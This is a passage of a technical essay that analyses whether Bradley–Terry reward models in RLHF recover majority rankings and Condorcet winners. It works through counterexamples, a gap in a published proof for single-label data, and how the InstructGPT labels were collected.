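In the low-noise row, A beats B with probability 0.70, but A beats C with probability only 0.60, while B beats C with probability 0.70. The scores of A and B differ by 0.2(μ_A + μ_B) − 0.1μ_C, so B overtakes A once C exceeds two thirds of the samples. With C at 80% and the others at 10% each, the weighted Borda scores are 0.60 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.47 for C. Even unlimited labels would put B first, although most labellers prefer A to B. Low noise preserves the majority order when every response is equally common, but not at these sampling frequencies.

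### Where the Condorcet winner ends up

Without any condition on the other preferences, a Condorcet winner w is at least sure not to come last. Its weighted Borda score is greater than one half, because it averages 1/2 for the comparison with itself and something larger for every other comparison. The average score of all the responses, weighted by μ, is

Σ_i μ_i B_i = Σ_i Σ_k μ_i μ_k p(i,k) = 1/2,

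because p(i,k) and p(k,i) have the same weight and add up to 1. Some response must therefore score below one half, and the fit ranks w above it. The same argument shows that a response that loses to every other one never comes first.

No stronger guarantee holds in general. Suppose there are 100 equally common responses, and one of them, w, beats each of the others with probability 0.501. Of the other 99, 98 beat one another with probability 0.5, and each of those 98 beats the hundredth response with probability 0.9. The win total is about 49.6 for w, 49.9 for each of the 98, and 10.3 for the hundredth, so w ranks 99th out of 100 despite being the Condorcet winner.

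A large enough majority puts it first. Suppose that all pairs have equal weight and that w beats every rival with probability above 1 − 1/n. Its win total is then greater than

(n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = n − 2 + 1/n.

Suppose w's win rate against each of the other n − 1 responses is above 1 − 1/n. Its win rates then add up to more than n − 2 + 1/n. A rival's total is below that number, because it can get at most n − 2 from the other responses and less than 1/n from w. The fit must therefore put w first. The threshold is 1/2 for two responses, 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four and 99/100 for a hundred.

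The threshold comes from voting theory. Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, proved that if at least (k − 1)/k of the voters prefer an alternative w to each of the others, where k is the number of alternatives, the Borda rule selects w. Their proof compares w with one rival at a time. Each voter who prefers w gives it at least one point more than the rival, and each voter who prefers the rival gives it at most k − 1 points more than w. If exactly (k − 1)/k of the voters prefer w to a rival, these differences can cancel, so w may tie for first place. If more than (k − 1)/k prefer w to every rival, w wins alone.

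For three responses, the threshold of two thirds cannot be lowered. Suppose that 65% of labellers rank w, B, C and the other 35% rank B, C, w. Then w beats each rival with probability 0.65, for a win total of 1.30. B beats w with probability 0.35 and C with probability 1, for a total of 1.35. B's fitted reward is about 0.08 higher than w's. The rewards stay finite although B always beats C, because the comparisons remain strongly connected. The gap shrinks as the first group's share rises towards two thirds, where the two rewards are equal.

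If responses are unequally common, the threshold changes. Let w beat every rival with probability at least q. Its weighted score is at least μ_w/2 + (1 − μ_w)q. A rival j scores at most μ_w(1 − q) + μ_j/2 + (1 − μ_w − μ_j). Comparing the two shows that w is sure to rank above j when

q > 1 − (μ_w + μ_j)/2.

With equal shares, this threshold is again 1 − 1/n. If w and j each make up 5% of the samples, w needs a majority above 95%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an excellent response that the language model seldom writes, the kind developers would like the reward model to find.

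Diss and Gori (2020), in *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, extend the result from the winner to the whole order. When all voters submit complete rankings of n alternatives, the Borda rule is guaranteed to rank one alternative above another if and only if more than (n − 1)/n of the voters prefer it. They also show that no other rule that awards fixed points for each position in a ranking gives this guarantee for smaller majorities. A rule that awards a point only for first place does not give it for any majority, even when every voter prefers the same alternative of the two.

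This extension depends on consistent labellers, but the guarantee for the Condorcet winner does not. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.90, B beats C with 0.90, and C beats A with 0.95. No mixture of complete rankings produces these probabilities, because each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, which limits the sum to 2, and here the sum is 2.75. Labellers who judge different pairs on different grounds could produce them. B's win total is then 1.00 and A's is 0.95, so the fit ranks B above A although 90% prefer A.

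The same counting shows that very large majorities cannot form a cycle if labellers have complete rankings. In a cycle of n responses, each ranking agrees with at most n − 1 of the n links, so the links cannot all have majorities above (n − 1)/n. Baharad and Nitzan trace this to a 1964 paper by Zalman Usiskin.

### Cycles and methods that need less

Low noise cannot hold when there is a cycle, even if a Condorcet winner beats every item in it. Suppose w beats A, B and C with probability 0.51 each, while A beats B with probability 0.80, B beats C with 0.65, and C beats A with 0.52. The win totals are 1.53 for w, 1.77 for A, 1.34 for B and 1.36 for C, so the fit ranks A first, ahead of the Condorcet winner w.

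*Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2015) shows that existing ranking algorithms can fail to put a Condorcet winner at the top when preferences contain cycles. It gives alternatives that provably rank the winner first, with bounds on the number of comparisons. Its methods also cover cases without a Condorcet winner, where one target is the top cycle, the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it.

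Their summary of the 2014 work states that several algorithms, including the Borda version, find an optimal ranking when preferences are acyclic. This is too broad for Borda scores, because the 2014 guarantee for Borda needs low noise. Xing's example has no cycle, but B still has the highest Borda score.

Some methods recover the majority ranking whenever one exists. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, choose the ordering that agrees with the most observed comparisons. In Xing's example, with equal numbers of labels on each pair, the average agreement is (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.88)/3 ≈ 0.69 for the ordering A, B, C and (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.88)/3 ≈ 0.63 for B, A, C. Each pair adds most to the total when the ordering follows its majority. A strict majority ranking follows the majority on every pair, so it has the highest expected agreement however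 unequal the pair frequencies are, as long as every pair has some labels. A large win on one pair cannot make up for a wrong order on another, although it can in a Bradley–Terry fit.

Zhang and Chen require a single ranking such that every rater is more likely to agree with it than to disagree, on every pair. Two raters with firmly opposed tastes would violate this. If each label instead comes from a new labeller drawn at random from the population, and all labels on a pair share the same preference probability, the requirement reduces to the existence of a strict majority ranking. In this setting, with N labellers who each judge one pair chosen uniformly at random, the number of wrongly ordered pairs is at most of the order of

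n³ log n/(N q²),

where q is the smallest difference between the shares on the two sides of a pair. A closest split of 51 to 49 instead of 60 to 40 reduces q from 0.20 to 0.02 and multiplies the number of labels in the bound by 100.

In simulations, the method substantially improved on existing ones when raters differed and sampling was uneven, and remained competitive when the Bradley–Terry model was true. Its main drawback is that finding the best ordering is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even ten responses have about 3.6 million orderings. If the collected majorities contain no ties or cycles, sorting the responses by their number of majority wins finds the best ordering directly, so the difficulty arises when noise or real disagreement creates cycles. The method also ranks only the responses in the data, and doesn't provide the reward gaps that reinforcement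 learning uses or a score for a new response.

Other methods reduce the number of labels needed by choosing each comparison based on earlier results. Ren and colleagues study how many comparisons such a procedure needs to find the exact ranking with probability at least 1 − δ, under assumptions that for pairs amount to weak stochastic transitivity. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume even less, only that a Condorcet winner exists. A response that loses to any other can be eliminated, so their procedure also uses comparisons between responses that are not the winner. Suppose a response loses to the winner by 51 to 49 and to another response by 90 to 10. The number of labels needed to establish a loss varies roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so the narrow loss would take about 1,600 times as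 many labels as the wide one. Under strong transitivity, no opponent beats a response more often than the winner does, so comparing it with another response would not take fewer labels. Saad and colleagues find that the number of comparisons required differs drastically from what methods designed for strong transitivity suggest.

Weak transitivity is enough to find an order, but it helps little in estimating the preference probabilities. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show that under strong transitivity the best achievable average squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant. If a majority prefers A to C, p(A,C) is above one half, but without a stronger condition the other pairs provide little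 information about how far above.

Labels can be used to test whether a majority ranking exists. Most earlier tests assume transitivity and look for violations. As Toyoda points out, failing to find one is not evidence that transitivity holds, since there may be too little data. Toyoda's test instead starts from the assumption that transitivity fails. It needs independent labels, with the same number m on each pair. Three responses can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the test adds up 2m · KL(s‖1/2) over the pairs whose majority would have to flip, where s is the observed share, and keeps the smaller sum. With more responses, it takes the smallest value over all groups of three. A result above about 4.23 supports transitivity at the 5% level.

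With 100 labels per pair and observed shares of 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.65 for A over C, a cycle in one direction requires flipping only the last pair, which gives 9.14. A cycle in the other direction requires flipping the first two, which gives 8.05. The test result is the smaller value, 8.05, which is enough to conclude that a ranking exists. With 50 labels per pair and the same shares, it would be 4.03, which is not enough. Passing the test does not justify a Bradley–Terry fit. With 200 labels per pair and shares equal to the probabilities in Xing's example, the result is again 8.05, but the fit still puts B above A. A developer can check the fit by comparing its order with the majority on each pair.

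## One label per pair

In Xing's example, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the wrong response first because B's 88% win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. This cannot happen if every pair has exactly one label. The chosen response then has 100% of the labels on that pair, however divided the population is, so every win counts the same. Xiao and colleagues prove that on such data, maximum likelihood recovers any strict majority ranking or Condorcet winner that the labels contain. Their conclusion is essentially right, but their proof assumes a finite fit, and no finite fit exists when one response has won all its comparisons.

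### The theorem and its proof

Assumption 3.1 in the paper requires that, for any two distinct responses, exactly one labeller says which is better. Different labellers may judge different pairs, and a single labeller's choices may form a cycle. Theorem 3.3 states that, under this assumption, reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. The first means that the fitted rewards reproduce the strict majority ranking if there is one, and the second that they put the Condorcet winner first if there is one. The majority ranking and the Condorcet winner are both defined by the collected labels, where a single vote is a majority.

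Xiao and colleagues justify assuming one label per pair on the grounds that a second labeller for every comparison would double the cost. In their introduction, they say that in practice each comparison has at most one labeller, but the theorem requires exactly one because missing comparisons can change the fitted order.

For the proof, write W_i for the number of labels that response i won. Every share p(i,j) is either 0 or 1, so

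W_i = Σ_{j≠i} p(i,j)

is the number of responses that i beats, which is its Copeland score. It is also n − 1 times i's Borda score, so the two scores give the same order. If a response w beats every other one, then W_w = n − 1. Each of the others has lost to w and has at most n − 2 wins. If there is a strict ranking, the response in place k beats the n − k responses below it and no others, so the win counts from top to bottom are n − 1, n − 2, and so on down to 0. A finite fit with equal weight on every pair ranks responses by win total, so it would return the right winner and the right ranking.

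The converse also holds. If all n win counts are different, they must be the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. The response with n − 1 wins beats every other response, the one with n − 2 wins loses only to it, and so on down, so the labels form a strict ranking. Therefore, if single-label data contain a cycle, at least two responses have the same number of wins.

With four responses there are six pairs and 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of labels, which fall into four types:

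| Win counts | Sets of labels | Condorcet winner | Strict ranking | Finite fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8 | No | No | No |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 24 | No | No | Yes |

The second row is the theorem's harder case, in which one response beats the other three, which form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a cycle must exist whenever there is no Condorcet winner, as in the last two rows.

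In an example of the last row, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The fitted model gives A and B equal scores, log 3 ≈ 1.10 above the score shared by C and D. A's predicted number of wins is 0.5 against B plus 0.75 against each of C and D, for a total of 2, which matches its two actual wins. D ranks well below A even though D won their only comparison.

### What fails under the same assumption

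Proposition 3.2 in the paper states that reward modelling on single-label data satisfies neither Pareto optimality nor majority consistency. Pareto optimality requires that if all the labels on a pair favour the same response, the fit ranks that response higher. Majority consistency requires that the fit put a response first if more than half of the labellers rank it first.

Three labels are enough to violate Pareto optimality. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Each response has one win, so the fit gives all three the same reward. The score equations hold because each response's predicted number of wins is σ(0) + σ(0) = 1. But the only label on A and B favours A, so Pareto optimality requires A's reward to be higher than B's.

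This is a weak criticism of maximum likelihood. When each pair has one label, that label is unanimous, so Pareto optimality requires the rewards to agree with every label. No method can produce such rewards if the labels contain a cycle. If they contain no cycle, they form a strict ranking, which Theorem 3.3 covers. The fit therefore satisfies Pareto optimality on single-label data whenever any method could. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in the text that no method can satisfy the condition in general when preferences may be cyclic. In their appendix they give a different reason, that the condition is not well defined on incomplete data, but their definition covers such data, because it refers only to the comparisons that exist.

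They also call majority consistency ill-defined, because a labeller whose choices form a cycle has no top response. Majority consistency can fail even when every labeller has a complete ranking. Suppose that two of three labellers rank A first and the third ranks A last. If the third labeller happens to judge both A against B and A against C, A loses both comparisons and receives the lowest reward. Theorem 3.3 does not prevent this, because A is not the Condorcet winner in the labels.

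### Why the proof leaves a gap

Xiao and colleagues set the gradient of the loss to zero and subtract one of the resulting equations from another. That step needs rewards at which the gradient is zero. For an undefeated response w, the score equation would be

n − 1 = Σ_{j≠w} σ(r_w − r_j).

Each of the n − 1 terms on the right is less than 1, so no finite rewards satisfy the equation. Raising r_w always lowers the loss.

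In single-label data, a Condorcet winner is always undefeated, and so is the top response in a strict ranking. The equations therefore have no solution whenever the theorem gives a guarantee. They have a solution in the last row of the table, where the labels contain no winner to recover.

A finite fit requires strong connection, so none exists when a response is undefeated. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* attributes this condition to Ford in 1957, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Zermelo. Ford stated the theorem for strengths that add up to 1. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it for rewards, which are on the logarithmic scale, under constraints such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero.

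The gap is in the June 2025 version of the paper. Xiao and colleagues derive the theorem as a special case of their theorem on majority-vote labels, whose proof has the same gap. Xiao's *Publications* lists the paper under 2025 as submitted and under review. Other papers already cite the theorem as established, including *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

Even if infinite rewards were allowed, only part of the theorem would hold. Suppose the strengths e^r must add up to 1. As the loss for a strict ranking approaches its lower limit, the top response's strength approaches 1 and all the others approach 0. The limiting strengths identify the Condorcet winner but not the order of the remaining responses.

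The four-response case with a cycle shows what happens to an actual fitting procedure. Let A beat B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. The likelihood of these labels can get as close as one likes to 1/8, with A certain to win its three comparisons and the other three decided by coin flips, but no finite rewards reach that value. If Zermelo's algorithm starts with equal strengths, B, C and D stay equal, and each pass adds exactly 2 to the ratio between A's strength and theirs. To see this, write a for A's strength and b for each of the others. The algorithm replaces them with

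a′ = 3/(3/(a + b)) = a + b and b′ = 1/(1/(a + b) + 2/(2b)) = b(a + b)/(a + 2b),

so the new ratio is a′/b′ = a/b + 2. The ratio starts at 1 and becomes 3, 5, 7 and so on. After k passes, A's reward is log(2k + 1) above the others, which is about 5.3 after 100 passes and has no limit. The convergence guarantee that Han and colleagues describe does not apply, because it requires strong connection.

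In this example, A ranks first after every pass even though the rewards never converge. Repairing the theorem requires replacing "the maximum likelihood fit" with something that exists and showing that it still has the right order.

### Adding a ridge penalty

One such replacement is the minimum of the loss with a ridge penalty, (λ/2)Σr_i², which always exists and is unique. With one label per pair, the penalty adds λr_k to the predicted side of each score equation. The subtraction argument still holds, as in the Borda theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, so the rewards rank the responses by number of wins for every positive λ. They therefore recover any Condorcet winner or strict ranking in the labels.

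In the example with A above a cycle, B, C and D receive equal rewards by symmetry. Adding the four score equations shows that all the rewards sum to zero. If g is the gap between A and the others, A's reward is therefore 3g/4 and each of the others is −g/4. A's score equation becomes 3 = 3σ(g) + 3λg/4, or

1/(1 + e^g) = λg/4.

The left side falls as g rises and the right side increases, so there is exactly one solution:

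| λ | Gap between A and the rest | Predicted chance that A beats each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.934 |
| 0.01 | 4.48 | 0.989 |
| 0.001 | 6.43 | 0.998 |
| 0.0001 | 8.46 | 0.9998 |

The gap grows without limit as λ approaches zero, because if it stayed below some fixed number, the left side would stay above some positive number while the right side went to zero.

The order is the same in every row, but the size of the gap depends on λ, which the developer chooses. The labels do not show how strongly people prefer A. A might have won each comparison because 99% of the population prefers it, or because one labeller from a population split 51 to 49 happened to favour it. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised model of reinforcement learning, with β = 5, a gap of 2.65 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 570,000, and a gap of 4.48 multiplies them by about 5 billion. The size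 of the gap therefore matters to a developer who trains on the reward values, but not to one who uses the rewards only to pick the best of several responses.

Changing the data slightly has a similar effect. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) transforms the table of wins and losses so that every item is strongly connected to the rest, which guarantees a unique finite fit. One simple transformation adds ε of a win to both responses in every pair. All pairs still have equal weight, 1 + 2ε, and every response gains (n − 1)ε wins, so the order of the win totals does not change. In the example, the gap between A and the others becomes log((1 + ε)/ε), which is 2.40 for ε = 0.1 and 4.62 for ε = 0.01. Label smoothing in machine learning does the same thing by replacing each 1 with a number slightly below 1 and each 0 with one slightly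 above 0.

### Following the gradient from zero

Developers don't usually solve the score equations. They start from some rewards, repeatedly move them in the direction that lowers the loss, and stop after a while. Gradient flow is an idealisation of this procedure with infinitely small steps. On single-label data without a penalty, each reward changes at the rate

dr_k/dt = W_k − Σ_{j≠k} σ(r_k − r_j).

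Suppose that all the rewards start at zero and that i has more wins than j. Let d = r_i − r_j. Whenever d is zero, i and j have equal rewards and therefore the same predicted total. The predicted totals then cancel, and d grows at the rate W_i − W_j, which is at least 1. So d becomes positive immediately. It stays positive for as long as training continues, because to return to zero it would have to be falling or momentarily level when it got there, and at zero it is always rising. If i and j have the same number of wins, d stays at zero.

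Gradient flow from zero therefore has the rewards in win-count order at every moment after the start. It doesn't matter that they never converge, or when the developer stops. In the four-response example, the gap between A and the others satisfies

g + e^g = 1 + 4t,

which gives 1.31 at time 1, 3.62 at time 10 and 5.98 at time 100. A leads throughout, by an amount that depends on the length of training in much the same way as it depended on λ.

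Unrestricted rewards reach the right order in finite time from any starting point. While r_i is below r_j, i's predicted total is also below j's, so r_i − r_j rises at a rate of at least W_i − W_j. If r_i starts 3 below r_j and i has one more win, the flow removes the deficit by time 3, and r_i stays above r_j after that.

Real training takes steps of finite size, and a large step could overshoot. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4. Hence if d is zero or positive, i's predicted total exceeds j's by at most (n − 2)d/4 + d/2 = nd/4. With step size η, the next value of d is therefore at least

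(1 − ηn/4)d + η(W_i − W_j),

which is positive if η is at most 4/n. For nine responses, steps of up to 0.44 preserve the order. This assumes that each step uses all the labels for the prompt and that the loss is their sum. Updates based on one label at a time need a separate argument. So does a neural network, where changing the reward of one response also changes others.

### A total loss below log 2

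A total loss below log 2 ≈ 0.693 also guarantees that the rewards order every labeled pair correctly, however they were fitted. Each label adds a positive amount, −log σ(r_w − r_l), to the loss. If the rewards tie the two responses or put them in the wrong order, r_w − r_l is zero or negative, and that label alone adds at least log 2.

When the labels form a strict ranking, some rewards always achieve this, because spacing the rewards further apart in ranked order brings the total loss as close to zero as one likes. For four responses, evenly spaced rewards with gaps of 1.6 give a total loss of about 0.64, which is low enough. The argument holds for any optimiser, starting point or kind of reward function.

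If the labels contain a cycle, the total loss cannot be below log 2, because any rewards must misorder or tie at least one pair in the cycle. A similar threshold works for a Condorcet winner w above a cycle. Let L* be the infimum of the loss on the labels that do not involve w. It is also the infimum of the total loss, because raising r_w far enough brings the loss on w's own labels arbitrarily close to zero. If the total loss is below L* + log 2, then w's own labels contribute less than log 2, since the other labels contribute at least L*. The rewards therefore order every pair involving w correctly and rank w first.

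In the four-response example, the loss on the cycle is smallest when B, C and D have equal rewards, so L* = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. Any rewards with a total loss below 4 log 2 ≈ 2.77 put A first, while equal rewards for all four responses give 6 log 2 ≈ 4.16. This supplies what the original proof lacks, an argument that works even if the loss has no minimum. Any procedure that brings the loss close enough to its lower limit recovers the Condorcet winner, and the strict ranking if the labels form one.

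The threshold is strict in practice. It applies to the sum over all pairs for a prompt, so with nine responses the average loss over the 36 labels must be below 0.019. A reward model that gave the response it favored in each pair a probability of 0.73, and agreed with the label 73% of the time, would have an average loss of about 0.58, roughly 30 times that limit. A model with a loss well above the threshold can still rank the responses correctly, but its loss does not guarantee that it does.

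### How OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT

Xiao and colleagues offer the theorem to explain why RLHF works well despite the failures that social choice theory predicts. How much it explains depends on whether developers collect labels as Assumption 3.1 describes. For evidence that they do, Xiao and colleagues rely mainly on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 with RLHF.

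OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor saw four to nine responses, rated each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and then ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise labels, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded about 200,000 to 1.2 million labels, less any ties. Ouyang and colleagues report that only one contractor labelled most comparisons, "for cost reasons".

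This supports the part of the assumption about one label per pair. But all the labels on a prompt came from one person's ranking, and pairs taken from a ranking cannot form a cycle. If the contractor put A above B and B above C, the label on A and C must favour A. Xiao and colleagues write that they know of no requirement for labellers to rank all the responses strictly, and the instructions did encourage ties between responses of similar quality. But the interface still required labellers to place every response in a single order, which is enough to rule out cycles.

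The theorem's harder case, a Condorcet winner above a cycle, therefore does not arise within a prompt that one contractor ranked. In the remaining case, a strict ranking, the theorem means only that the fit returns the contractor's order. Any sensible method would do the same, including the methods that fail when many labellers disagree. So the theorem gives little reason to think that maximum likelihood is especially good at finding winners.

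Other descriptions of practice lead to a similar result. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) presents the same procedure, in which one labeller ranks all K responses, as typical for language models. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, say instead that typical RLHF datasets consist of pairwise comparisons, not complete rankings. Xiao and colleagues observe that some public datasets compare only two responses per prompt. If such a pair has only one label, no other label for that prompt can contradict it.

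The harder case would matter if different people judged different pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. As a rough model, suppose that there is a true ranking and that each label independently agrees with it with probability 0.84. Two such labels on the same pair would then agree with each other 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time. If a separate labeller judged each pair, the labels would look like this:

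| Responses per prompt | Labels contain a Condorcet winner | Labels form a strict ranking | Winner above a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 63% | 10% |
| 9 | 31% | 1% | 30% |

With nine responses, almost every prompt would contain a cycle. Theorem 3.3 would then be useful for about 30% of prompts, but would guarantee nothing for more than two thirds, because their labels would contain no winner. A developer who has one contractor rank all nine responses avoids the cycles, but only because one person's opinion decides every comparison.

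Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also departed from the assumption of one label per pair by dropping tied pairs before training. If a single ranking of four responses has B and C tied, five labels remain instead of six. A fit to such a ranking still gets the order right, because the log 2 argument uses only the remaining labels, and some rewards satisfy all of them. The tied responses also have the same opponents and the same results, so an unrestricted fit with a ridge penalty gives them equal rewards. Dropping comparisons other than ties can make the order wrong.

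The training procedure comes close to the conditions of the gradient argument. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. With K responses to a prompt, each response could contribute to K − 1 separate updates. They solved this by putting all of a prompt's comparisons into one batch element, so that each update used the contractor's whole ranking, and by making only one pass. Lambert adds that averaging over a prompt's comparisons keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. Within a prompt, the averaging multiplies every label by the same factor, so it does not affect the order.

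If the rewards for a prompt were unrestricted and started out equal, one such update would move each by an amount proportional to W_k − (K − 1)/2, which would put them in the contractor's order. A second pass would keep that order and widen the gaps. Since every ranked prompt has an undefeated response, nothing in the loss would stop the gaps from widening further. This may partly explain why Ouyang and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch quickly worsened the loss on held-out data, though a neural network can also overfit in other ways.

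Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and majority preference in practice "largely incidental", a by-product of paying for only one label per comparison. They warn that it could disappear if developers paid for more. With three labels on each pair, the shares can be 1/3 or 2/3 as well as 0 or 1, and a large win can again outweigh a narrow loss. Suppose A beats both B and C by two labels to one, and B beats C by three to none. A and B then each have four wins out of six, so the fit gives them the same reward, although A is the Condorcet winner.

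## Unequal and missing comparisons

The Borda result assumes that every pair has the same number of labels, or that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently. Many datasets satisfy neither assumption. Labellers may judge one pair hundreds of times and another never. The fitted order then depends on which pairs they saw as well as on their preferences.

### Why the pair weights matter

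Let m_kj be the number of labels on responses k and j, with m_kj = 0 if nobody compared them. The score equation for k becomes

Σ_{j≠k} m_kj p(k,j) = Σ_{j≠k} m_kj σ(r_k − r_j).

The proof of the Borda result subtracts one response's equation from another's and matches up the terms for each shared opponent. That works only if the opponent has the same weight in both equations. If the counts have product form, m_kj = w_k w_j for positive numbers w, then dividing k's equation by w_k leaves each opponent j with weight w_j in every equation, so the rewards follow the weighted Borda score with μ proportional to w. Without product form, no such division makes the weights agree.

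With three responses, any positive counts have product form, because one can set w_A = √(m_AB m_AC/m_BC) and choose the other two in the same way. Four responses need m_AB m_CD = m_AC m_BD = m_AD m_BC, which haphazardly collected counts will rarely satisfy. The following example violates it badly:

| Pair | Share won by the first | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 10 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 1,000 |
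| A and D | 0.90 | 10 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 10 |
| B and D | 0.90 | 1,000 |
| C and D | 0.60 | 1,000 |

A beats B and does as well as B against C and D. These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so the fit would put A first with any product-form counts. With the counts in the table, it puts B above A by about 1.26. Nearly all of A's labels come from comparisons with C, and nearly all of B's from comparisons with D. Since C beats D only 60% of the time, the model places C and D close together, so a 90% win rate against D leads to a much higher score than a 60% win rate against C. A also wins 90% of the time against D, but only ten labels come from that comparison.

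If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the effect of uneven counts disappears with enough data, as the result of Pukdee and colleagues on exact fits implies. Even very sparse comparisons can be enough. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) reviews results for designs that include each pair at random with the same probability. As the number of responses n grows, the errors in all the rewards shrink together if the average response has at least a constant multiple of log n opponents, about the fewest needed to link all the responses. The known conditions for unbalanced designs are more restrictive.

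### The counterexample of Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives the best-known example of a fit that contradicts a strict majority ranking. The pairs have unequal numbers of labels: A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is A, B, C. With A's reward set to zero, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B 0.316 and C −1.256, so B comes first. The Thurstone model also puts B first, with a reward of 0.217.

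In this example, B would still come first if every pair were compared equally often. With the same shares, the win totals would be 1.20 for A, 1.31 for B and 0.49 for C. B leads because of the lopsided result between B and C, as in Xing's example. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* is therefore wrong about this example when it comments that these results "strongly depend" on varying the number of comparisons across pairs.

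Noothigattu and colleagues explain the reversal by holding C's wins over B at one and raising B's wins over C from 1 to 10. B's reward rises and passes A's at about four wins over C. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards are equal at exactly four, when every pair has five labels and A and B each have six wins in total.

They also sampled datasets with all three majority shares uniform between 0.5 and 1, and found that the Bradley–Terry fit broke the majority ranking in 16.6% of them. Equal counts give almost exactly this figure. Let u, v and z be the margins of A over B, A over C and B over C, rescaled to run from 0 (a tie) to 1 (unanimity). B's win total exceeds A's when z > 2u + v, and C's exceeds B's when u > 2z + v. These two cases cannot both happen, and each has probability 1/12, so the total is 1/6.

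Unequal counts can still reverse an order on their own. In the next two datasets, every majority share is the same, and only the number of labels on B and C differs:

| A against B | A against C | B against C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 30 to 10 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.94 |

If B wins 75% of its comparisons with C and the other pairs keep five labels each, B overtakes A once the B-C pair has more than ten labels. Collecting more data on one pair can therefore remove the Condorcet winner from first place, even if every pair's win rate stays the same.

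The paper finds that maximum likelihood satisfies two other axioms. The first is a form of Pareto efficiency, weaker than the Pareto optimality that Xiao and colleagues use. Suppose that A beats B more often than B beats A and that, against each remaining response, A has more wins and fewer losses than B. Then A's reward is at least as high as B's. The proof is that if A's reward were lower, swapping the two rewards would make A's extra wins and B's extra losses more probable, so the original rewards could not have been the best fit.

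The second axiom is monotonicity. Adding a label in which A beats B never lowers A's reward, or raises B's, relative to any other response. A labeller who prefers A to B therefore cannot hurt A by labelling that pair truthfully. The proof for general models is long, but Noothigattu and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry case is easier and was already known.

Maximum likelihood also fails separability, an axiom requiring that if the fits to two datasets both rank A above C, the fit to the combined data does too. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats C by 6 to 4 in both datasets. C also beats B by 100 to 1 in the first, and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. Each dataset lacks one pair, so nothing in it conflicts with the majority for A over C, and the fit ranks A above C. The combined data contain a cycle with two very large majorities, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts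 C above A by about 3.9. Noothigattu and colleagues call this "perfectly sensible", since two near-unanimous results outweigh a narrow one. But a developer can't check the ranking from a merged dataset by checking the ranking from each batch.

### When whole pairs are missing

In each of those two batches, the compared pairs form no loop. The fit can then match every observed share exactly, and it infers the missing comparisons by adding up log-odds. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show how much this can matter when majorities form a cycle. Take the three equal groups from the standard example, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If labellers never compare A with C, the fitted rewards are 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when in fact A wins only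 a third of the time. Leaving out A and B instead puts B first, and leaving out B and C puts C first. (The paper describes the preferences for A over B and B over C as shared by all annotators, but its own table of preferences gives only majorities.)

Unlike a cycle, Xing's example has a majority ranking (A, B, C), and whether the fit recovers it depends on which pair is missing. If A and C are not compared, the fit returns the right ranking. If A and B are not compared, it puts B above A by 1.59, because B's 88% win over C is so much larger than A's 60% win over C. If B and C are not compared, it puts A first and ties B and C.

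### Single-label data with gaps

When every pair has exactly one label, fitting with a ridge penalty or by gradient flow from zero puts any Condorcet winner first and recovers any strict ranking. If some pairs have no label, the winner is still guaranteed to come first as long as it has been compared with every other item.

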